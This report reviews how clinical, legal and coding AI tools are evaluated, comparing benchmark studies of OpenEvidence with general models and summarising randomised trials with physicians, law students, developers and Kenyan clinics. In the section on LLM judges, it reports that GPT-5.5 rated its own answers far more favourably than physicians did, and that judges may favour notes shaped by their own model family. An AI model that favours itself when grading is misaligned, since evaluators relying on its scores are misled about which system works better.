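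OpenEvidence's largest win was for source quality, which is odd because these physicians couldn't see any citations. Some answers name a guideline in the text, which gave the physicians some basis for judging sources. They may also have given high marks for sources to answers they liked for other reasons. Among the physicians who did see citations, OpenEvidence's win difference on verifiability was 59.7 points. Citations help a doctor check an answer, but Feng and colleagues warn that they can also reveal which product the answer came from.

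These physicians also disagreed often. When two rated the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 52% for random ratings on a five-point scale. Weighted kappa was 0.23 to 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on verifiability. The paper calls agreement on those four criteria "moderate to high", which overstates it.

The raters may not be typical of US physicians. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of those had an OpenEvidence account. When Feng and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the others. Familiarity may have helped OpenEvidence, but it doesn't explain the whole lead.

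### What each side had at stake

OpenEvidence was closely involved in the study it won. Palmer (2026) reported in the STAT News article *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that the company approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper came out. It helped plan the data collection, provided the questions, and recruited and paid the physicians. It sent the first invitations on 16 June, four days after the paper came out.

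None of the study's authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence. They fixed the analysis in advance, and their statistician ran it without knowing which system was which. They also published every question, answer and rating. These safeguards made it hard for the company to influence the analysis, but they didn't remove its influence over the choice of questions and raters.

OpenEvidence accused the NYU authors of having their own conflict of interest. Spichak (2026) describes the charge in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news report in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The company says the authors had asked for access to its system to power a competing in-house product, and the paper appeared after the company refused. It asked *Nature Medicine* for a retraction and a public apology. Eric Oermann, the paper's senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed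 relevant interests as the journal and his institution required. He declined to comment further.

The public evidence doesn't settle this dispute. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski notes in *Benchmark bickering* that some of the company's claims concern private events he can't check. The preprint does disclose that Oermann consults for Google, whose Gemini had the highest average in the physicians' ratings. Blinded physicians wouldn't know which answer either side wanted them to prefer, but either side's motives could affect the choice of questions. Outsiders can inspect that choice in Feng and colleagues' data but not in NYU's, because the NYU team published only its rubric and some sample questions.

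The companies also objected to the NYU study's methods. OpenEvidence argued that the general models had seen the benchmark questions and answers, and that HealthBench rewarded arbitrary points of style. It said one of its answers lost 20% for leaving out a particular email header. These are fair objections to the benchmarks, but prior exposure to the questions can't explain the result on NYU's private queries. Kucharski also points out that OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam the year before.

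UpToDate's owner complained that the NYU study used a small sample that nobody could reproduce and had no rigorous standard for a correct answer. Feng and colleagues' study is larger and open, but it also lacks such a standard.

### Which differences could explain the reversal

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | Clinicians using NYU's private GPT | Physicians using OpenEvidence |
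| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Raters | 12 physicians, with no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Task | Score one answer from 1 to 4 | Compare two answers on a five-point scale |
| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, completeness, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
| Display | Each system's own length and format | The same format for all systems |
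| How the team reached OpenEvidence | By hand through the website, February 2026 | By API, June 2026 |
| Result for OpenEvidence | 3.24, against 3.52 to 3.62 for the general models | Accuracy win difference of 24.7 points |

In each study, the real questions came from people using the kind of tool that won. Doctors choose a tool partly because they expect it to handle the question well. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher who took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If other doctors do the same, each set of questions favours the product it came from.

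The tasks may also differ. One NYU example asks for a patient-friendly list of warning signs for back pain. Feng and colleagues left out documentation and other tasks that weren't clinical decision support, so they might have excluded that request. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's queries were short and the other study's were far longer. That explanation is less convincing, because the 20 random examples Feng and colleagues print are each a sentence or less.

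HealthBench's questions come from neither group of users, so they offer a partial test. Feng and colleagues' physicians compared answers to 187 of them and again preferred OpenEvidence, with a win difference of 14.1 points (3.3 to 25.3) on accuracy and 24.7 points (10.0 to 39.1) on clinical utility. OpenEvidence's win therefore didn't depend on questions from its own users, though those questions may have widened its lead.

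This result also conflicts with the NYU team's LLM panel, which put OpenEvidence far behind on the same benchmark. It would be easy to conclude that the panel was wrong and the specialists right, but the two groups were doing different things:

- The panel checked answers against HealthBench's written criteria, while the specialists decided for themselves which answer was better.
- The panel graded OpenEvidence answers from September 2025 against general models from February 2026. The specialists compared systems from June 2026.
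- The teams used different samples of HealthBench questions, and only Feng and colleagues limited theirs to decision support.

Newer general models can't explain the reversal, since they should have made it harder for OpenEvidence to win. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies, and it beat OpenEvidence with NYU's physicians but lost to it with the physicians in the other study. OpenEvidence could have improved a lot between February and June, but it publishes no version numbers, so outsiders can't easily tell.

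The choice of criteria probably contributed to the opposite results. NYU's physicians rated clarity, where OpenEvidence did worst, but didn't rate citations. The specialists in the other study rated sources and verifiability, where a tool built around citations should do well, and had no separate score for clarity. The studies differ less on correctness, where the NYU authors describe OpenEvidence as comparable to the other systems. Their findings on completeness are harder to reconcile, because NYU's physicians often complained that OpenEvidence left things out, while the specialists rated it the most complete of their four systems.

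One possible reason is how each team got the answers. NYU queried the general models through an API, which lets a program send questions directly. The clinical tools didn't offer one, so the team typed every query into their websites, where hidden settings could have shortened the answers. A reviewer suggested matching the answers' length and format, but the team declined, arguing that a wordy or badly laid out answer is a real fault in a product. That argument is reasonable for OpenEvidence, which doctors normally use through its website or app. But few doctors use GPT through an API, so the team didn't test the general models in the form doctors normally use.

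A third study helps a little. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built *First, do NOHARM*, a benchmark of real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and a system does badly if it recommends a harmful action or omits an important one. According to Palmer, four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases in the July 2026 version, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models.

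The result adds support for the clinical tools on questions of this kind, because the cases didn't come from users of OpenEvidence or of a hospital chatbot. Wu and colleagues also tested some products by hand, and these products scored lower in the manual tests than through the API whenever both scores were available. Most of the manual tests took place earlier, in April and May, so the products may have improved before the API tests. Even so, when a team tests one product by hand and another through an API, the difference in access may affect the result.

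The reversal could come from differences in the questions, the raters, the criteria, or how the teams collected answers, or from changes in OpenEvidence. All of these varied at once, so comparing the two studies can't show how much each contributed. The rating format seems less likely to explain the reversal alone, because scoring answers separately can hide small differences but wouldn't normally turn a clear loser into a clear winner.

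Researchers could separate some of these causes with existing data. Feng and colleagues' answers are public, so a new group of physicians could score them one at a time on NYU's four criteria. If OpenEvidence then lost, differences in the questions and system versions couldn't explain the opposite result. Specialists could also compare answers to NYU's queries, but NYU would have to release them first.

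### LLM judges on the same pairs

Feng and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the pairs of answers that the physicians had compared. The models judged them on the same five criteria, without being told which system had written each answer. Feng and colleagues report that the models' judgments generally matched the physicians' on the best system but not on the order of the rest.

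To measure this, Feng and colleagues used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which compares the systems two at a time. Four systems make six pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{6}$$

With only six pairs and no ties, tau can take just seven values, each 0.33 from the next. Feng and colleagues report an average for each judge. If this is a plain average over the five criteria, it can be converted back into a count of pairs out of 30:

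| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| Jury of all three | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

Random rankings would match 15 pairs on average, so the jury's ranking was no better than chance. The jury also did worse than two of its three members.

The physicians put OpenEvidence first on every criterion, but GPT-5.5 and the jury must each have put another system first on at least one. A judge that puts OpenEvidence first ranks at least three of the six pairs in the same order as the physicians, so its tau on that criterion can't be negative. GPT-5.5 and the jury both have negative average taus.

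The physicians placed GPT-5.5's answers last on all five criteria. GPT-5.5 rated them much more favourably, especially for accuracy and clinical utility. This fits the wider pattern of self-preference that Ansari and colleagues found using the same 620 questions. But if GPT-5.5 had only moved itself from last place to first and kept the physicians' order for the other systems, its tau would have been zero, so it must also have disagreed with the physicians on some of the other pairs.

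A rank correlation over four systems is a very coarse measure. On accuracy, the physicians' scores for Claude and Gemini were only 0.6 points apart, with intervals of about eight points either way. Swapping just these two lowers a judge's tau from 1 to 0.67, even though the physicians hardly distinguished them and a second group of physicians could easily have swapped them too. The five criteria also aren't independent tests, since a judge that likes an answer for one reason tends to rate it highly for others. The figures are good evidence that the jury didn't reproduce the physicians' ranking, but they don't measure precisely how well or badly it did.

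The set-up may also have put the judges at a disadvantage. Feng and colleagues ran them with minimal reasoning and no graded examples. The prompt told them to reserve ties for answers they couldn't tell apart, while the physicians could simply choose "about equal" and often did. This could help explain why the judges' win differences were more extreme, which the paper describes as overconfidence.

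NYU's HealthBench panel used models from the same three companies as the judges that compared answers directly, and those judges mostly preferred OpenEvidence. Its low HealthBench score therefore can't simply be due to a general bias against its answers among LLM judges. HealthBench's criteria and the age of the OpenEvidence answers are at least as plausible as causes. A hospital that read only the panel's HealthBench scores couldn't have known that similar judges preferred OpenEvidence in direct comparisons.

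### What neither study measured

Neither study checked the models' answers against established correct answers. Feng and colleagues' physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on five criteria. That leaves little time to look anything up, so "more accurate" mostly means that the answer more closely matched what a specialist already believed. A specialist's opinion is valuable, but two minutes may not be enough to notice one wrong dose in an otherwise good answer.

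Neither team checked whether the citations supported the claims attached to them. The NYU authors acknowledge that they left out citation quality and response time. Feng and colleagues asked which answer had more authoritative sources and which was easier to verify, but an article from a respected journal can fail to support the claim it is cited for.

Both studies tested single replies, but a doctor who gets a vague answer can ask a follow-up question. Feng and colleagues excluded questions from the middle of a conversation. They also gave the general models little clinical prompting, so a hospital that writes its own instructions for GPT could get different results. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging complete recommendations improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse, although the clinical tools still performed better as a group.

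Most importantly, no physician in either study used an answer to treat a patient, so the studies can't show whether doctors would have noticed the errors, ignored good advice, or made the same decision without any AI. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems will improve patient outcomes. Several researchers whom Palmer interviewed cited work in Kenyan clinics as a strong example of research based on outcomes.

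## Testing the model in practitioners' hands

A doctor who uses a clinical AI tool may leave a symptom out of the question, ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Checking the reply also takes time.

This means that the model with the better answers can be the worse tool. Suppose doctors working alone reach the right diagnosis in 40% of cases, and never abandon a right diagnosis after seeing a model's suggestion. Model A is right 90% of the time, but its replies are dense, and doctors who started out wrong adopt only half of its correct suggestions. Model B is right 80% of the time, and they adopt 70% of its correct suggestions. If the models' errors are unrelated to the doctors', the doctors' final accuracy is

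$$\text{with A: } 0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.90 \times 0.50 = 0.67$$

$$\text{with B: } 0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.74$$

A judge panel would rank A first, but the doctors do better with B.

To find out which model is the better tool, an evaluator can randomly assign people to work with one model, a rival model, or their usual resources, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. Everyone does the same kind of task, and the evaluator scores the work people submit rather than the model's text.

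### Members of the public using chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran this experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice. Three groups each used one LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches. Each group gave 600 responses. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario and listed the relevant conditions.

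Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

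The scoring may partly explain the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. But the scoring can't explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group, since both groups were scored the same way.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were right, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and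 the other to lie down in a dark room.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions the participant lists, on average (95% CI) | 0.42 to 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.43 |

A different model leads in each row. Most of the differences in the lower two rows could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that Llama 3's lead when working alone carried over to the people using it.

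Neither simulated users nor exam questions predicted these results well. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, and these simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time. Across scenarios, their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real people's scores, and their scores for choosing a course of action were only weakly related. Models sometimes scored above 80% on multiple-choice exam questions about conditions for which their human users scored below 20%.

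The participants were members of the public, and the models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Practitioners would probably lose less information when first describing a case to the model. Ranji points out in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* that clinicians are trained to turn a patient's story into a standard summary, the form of input that LLMs handle well.

### Physicians making diagnoses

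*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known trial with physicians, is also old. It gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Scorers who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses and the reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (−4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

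That 92% comes from only three runs through the cases. The rubric gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis and no points for a blank, so GPT-4 may have gained some of its lead by filling in the form more thoroughly than a busy physician would. Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompting might have helped the physicians, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that they didn't test any of their explanations.

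Later trials found clearer benefits:

| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

*From Tool to Teammate* (2026) tried to fix the problem that Goh and colleagues had found. It customised GPT-4 to collaborate with the physician on the diagnosis and tested two ways of working with it, both of which raised scores.

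Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested GPT-5 with 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group gave up to three diagnoses for a case, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise their answer. Participants did not write prompts, so they could not leave out information the model needed. The main remaining problem was that physicians ignored good advice. They corrected only 85 of the 178 responses in which they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right.

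The AI group got 25% of cases right before seeing the suggestions, compared with 37% for the group that never saw any. The two groups had similar backgrounds, so the difference may be due to chance, or physicians may have tried less hard when they knew help was coming. A before-and-after comparison would have shown a gain of 32 points with GPT-5, but the comparison between groups shows a gain of 20. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* has only a before-and-after comparison. Its senior physicians' accuracy rose from 59% to 83% after they saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they were also looking at the same cases a second time.

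In the kidney trial, the physicians without GPT-5 had nothing else to consult, so the trial shows that GPT-5 is better than nothing but not whether it is better than a reference work. Goh and colleagues used a tougher comparison.

Training may help too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues, run in a lower-middle-income country, in which physicians who had taken a course in using AI scored 71% with an LLM and 43% without one. How the advice is presented also matters. In the radiology experiment *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians with LLM advice did better overall, but neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly helped on its own. A trial therefore tests a model together with its interface, and the result may not hold for the same model in another product.

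Better work can also take longer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in five written cases. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case. A busy clinic might reasonably decide that the improvement doesn't justify the extra time.

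### Following bad advice

Only one of the 69 initially correct answers in the kidney trial became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. This may understate how often wrong suggestions mislead practitioners, because the 69 seem to include every initially correct answer, and GPT-5's suggestion was probably right for many of them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that tested how deliberate errors in a model's advice affected 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output. One group could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations on six cases, while the other group's recommendations contained errors in three of the six. The flawed advice lowered diagnostic scores by 14 points (8 to 20). If the whole drop came from those three cases,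 scores on them fell by an average of about 28 points.

The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Their comparison can't fully show this, because the other group had good advice on all six cases. A physician who ignored every flawed recommendation would still have lacked good advice on those cases, and would probably have scored lower. A third group with no advice would separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

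*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial of a voice assistant in which 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they saw the suggestion and 39% of the time if they didn't. Showing the suggestion therefore accounts for about 17 of the 56 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance in a sample this small.

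Overall, doctors had the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62% without it. The doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. GPT-4o played the patients, and the assistant also ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. Simulated users predicted real ones badly in Bean and colleagues' study, so the benefit could be quite different with real patients.

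### Legal work

The clearest recent legal example comes from debt collection. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the plaintiff by default, but its staff should first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool for this with the Los Angeles court. The tool uses GPT-4.1 to assess whether a case meets each of seven requirements, and quotes the lines in the filings that support each answer.

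In the trial, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with some randomly assigned to use the tool. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students without the tool, 94% for students with it, and 93% for the tool alone. Students with the tool were also 26% faster. They sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the tool's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. The quotations probably helped, since checking a quoted line is quicker than searching 55 pages for it, but the trial didn't test this because no group used the tool without quotations.

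Average accuracy can hide the benefit that matters most. One requirement is that the plaintiff not ask for more money than in the original complaint. The tool raised accuracy on this requirement only from 90% to 91%, because most cases had no defect and students usually passed them even without it. But students caught 17 of the 18 defects with the tool, compared with 11 without it.

The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, whereas court staff spend about four minutes. The court had rejected none of the 92 cases in the researchers' sample on these requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Even students without the tool did better than the court, so the court might gain a good deal from the checklist alone.

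*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a "best tool" claim because it compares two rival tools with each other as well as with no AI. Each of 127 law students did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources before it answers (Michigan Law, 2025). Both tools clearly improved quality, and both raised productivity on five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. An earlier trial (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly.

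According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), Vincent mainly improved speed and o1-preview mainly improved quality. Vincent also avoided adding invented material. Neither tool was best overall. A firm that bills fixed fees for routine letters might choose differently from one that writes appeals, and a single ranking of the models' answers would not help either much. Newer models have since replaced o1-preview, so the study's design is now more useful than its result.

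### Software developers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the trial that found the largest gap between users' impressions and the measured results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

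Tasks took 19% longer with AI (2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left the AI less to add. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't apply to newcomers or small new projects.

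METR's first trial also no longer reflects current tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original trial (38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers even these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to keep people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

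METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because developers held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. That is likely, though it assumes the developers could tell which tasks those were. Developers in the original trial were wrong about whether AI was helping them at all.

Another METR study tested whether people who maintain software would accept code that had passed automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, counts a model's code as correct if it passes the tests. In March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 pieces of AI-written code without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model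 with 34% approval scores 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rates were still 24 points below the test scores on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code had poor style, but some broke other code or failed to fix the problem. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review.

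The maintainers also noticed differences that did not show up in the test results. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed the tests on 60 to 63 of the 95 problems, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

### What users feel and what a trial measures

After finishing their tasks, the developers in METR's first trial estimated that AI had made them 20% faster. They could judge time reasonably well in general, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and has to imagine how long the other way would have taken. Experts who hadn't done the work were even further off, predicting that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

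| Trial | What users reported | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 20% faster | 19% slower |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | High usefulness and satisfaction | Diagnoses more accurate, consultations 11% longer |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Confidence of 7 instead of 6 | Accuracy of 58% instead of 37% |
| Worledge and colleagues | Slightly more confident, possibly by chance | More accurate and 26% faster |

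Users' impressions were roughly right in the kidney and court trials but badly wrong about speed in the software trial. An evaluator can't know beforehand whether users' impressions will be accurate, so a satisfaction survey is a poor substitute for timing users and scoring their work.

Ratings capture things that timing tasks misses. Some of METR's developers said working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the trial. A tool that makes work less tiring may be worth having even if it saves no time. Users can also explain why they ignored a suggestion, so the evaluator learns what to fix. It makes sense to ask users about effort, annoyance and whether they would keep the tool, and to measure speed and accuracy directly.

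### Designing the trial

The comparison group determines which claims the trial can support. A hospital that already pays for a reference work should let the control group use it. Comparing two models usually takes many more responses than comparing one model with none, because the difference is smaller. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, detecting a rise in accuracy from 40% to 60% takes about 95 independent responses per group, while detecting a rise from 55% to 60% takes about 1,500. Having each person use every tool on different tasks, as Schwarcz and colleagues did, reduces the number needed by removing differences between people from the comparison. The evaluator should also count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who never opened the tool, because staff don't benefit from a tool they don't use.

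Training in the trial should match what staff will get in practice. A tool can look much better after a half-day course than it will when staff get only a one-line email. If only one group takes the course, the course's benefit will look like the tool's.

Written cases give everyone a tidy set of facts, so they leave out much of the work of gathering information. Real tasks include that work, but METR's second trial shows that letting people choose which tasks to submit can skew the results. To avoid this, an evaluator can take the next 20 cases in the queue and set the time limit that staff normally face.

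Scorers shouldn't know which group produced the work. Hiding the labels may not be enough, since a model's phrasing and layout are often recognisable, so it helps to have all participants fill in the same form. LLM judges can do some of the scoring if their scores have matched those of experts on this kind of work. But participants often paste in text from the model they used, and a judge from the same model family may then favour their group.

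## Testing whether outcomes improve

Experiments with set tasks can show that practitioners do better work with a model. To find out whether the people they serve are better off, an evaluator has to track what happens to those people. The most thorough attempt so far is a pair of studies at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who train for about three years, run the consultations there and treat everything from coughs to chest pain, usually without a doctor to consult.

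Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points during a visit. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can choose to read. A red alert pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing. The officer still makes every decision.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one officer, Vyonne Njeri, described a typical success. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Stories like this show how the tool can help, but they don't establish how often it helps.

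### Fewer errors in 2025

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Its two groups add up to 39,579, and the larger figure seems to come from two swapped digits. Penda had randomly given half the officers in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians then looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had used it.

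After a month of settling in, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. This disagreement probably didn't create the difference between the groups, because random disagreement tends to hide an effect. But the number of errors counted depends heavily on which physician is counting.

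Korom and colleagues also gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same rating form. Both agreed with the physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with each other, so they would have passed a check against the expert agreement baseline. Yet treatment errors among officers with the tool were 22% lower by GPT-4.1's ratings and 19% lower by o3's, compared with 13% by the physicians'. The models may have rated more consistently and so detected more of a real effect. Or they may have favored notes that another OpenAI model had shaped, a possibility Korom and colleagues raise. An evaluator who relied only on the LLM judges could easily have overstated the benefit.

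The patients' own reports were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16 minutes instead of 13.

OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. OpenAI's announcement, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), led with the reduction in errors. It also said that Penda was already running a randomised trial to measure patient outcomes.

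### The trial that followed patients

That trial ran in 16 clinics from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients. They used **cluster randomisation**, which assigns whole groups of people instead of individuals. Each cluster was one officer's patients, and 52 officers used the tool while 51 worked without it. If patients had been assigned individually, officers would have applied what they learned from the tool's alerts to patients in the comparison group, making the difference between the groups less clear.

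Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or having an adverse event. Adverse events included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions as well as deaths. Two family physicians independently judged each reported event.

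The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the tool did well again. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnoses, 1.71 times for treatment plans and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes. (The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.)

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool but could be due to chance.

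### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. The most likely reason is that the two groups of officers saw different proportions of their patients at each clinic. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic in the trial, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker or more likely to come back, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics.

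An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because more of the patients treated with it attend the clinic that sees sicker people. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic removes most of the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic. Adjusting for officer also keeps one busy officer with unusually many failures from dominating the result.

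The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it relies on a statistical model of only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic. The model's estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, which matters because there were so few failures. Randomising officers separately within each clinic, as Penda did in 2025, would have made the groups more alike from the start.

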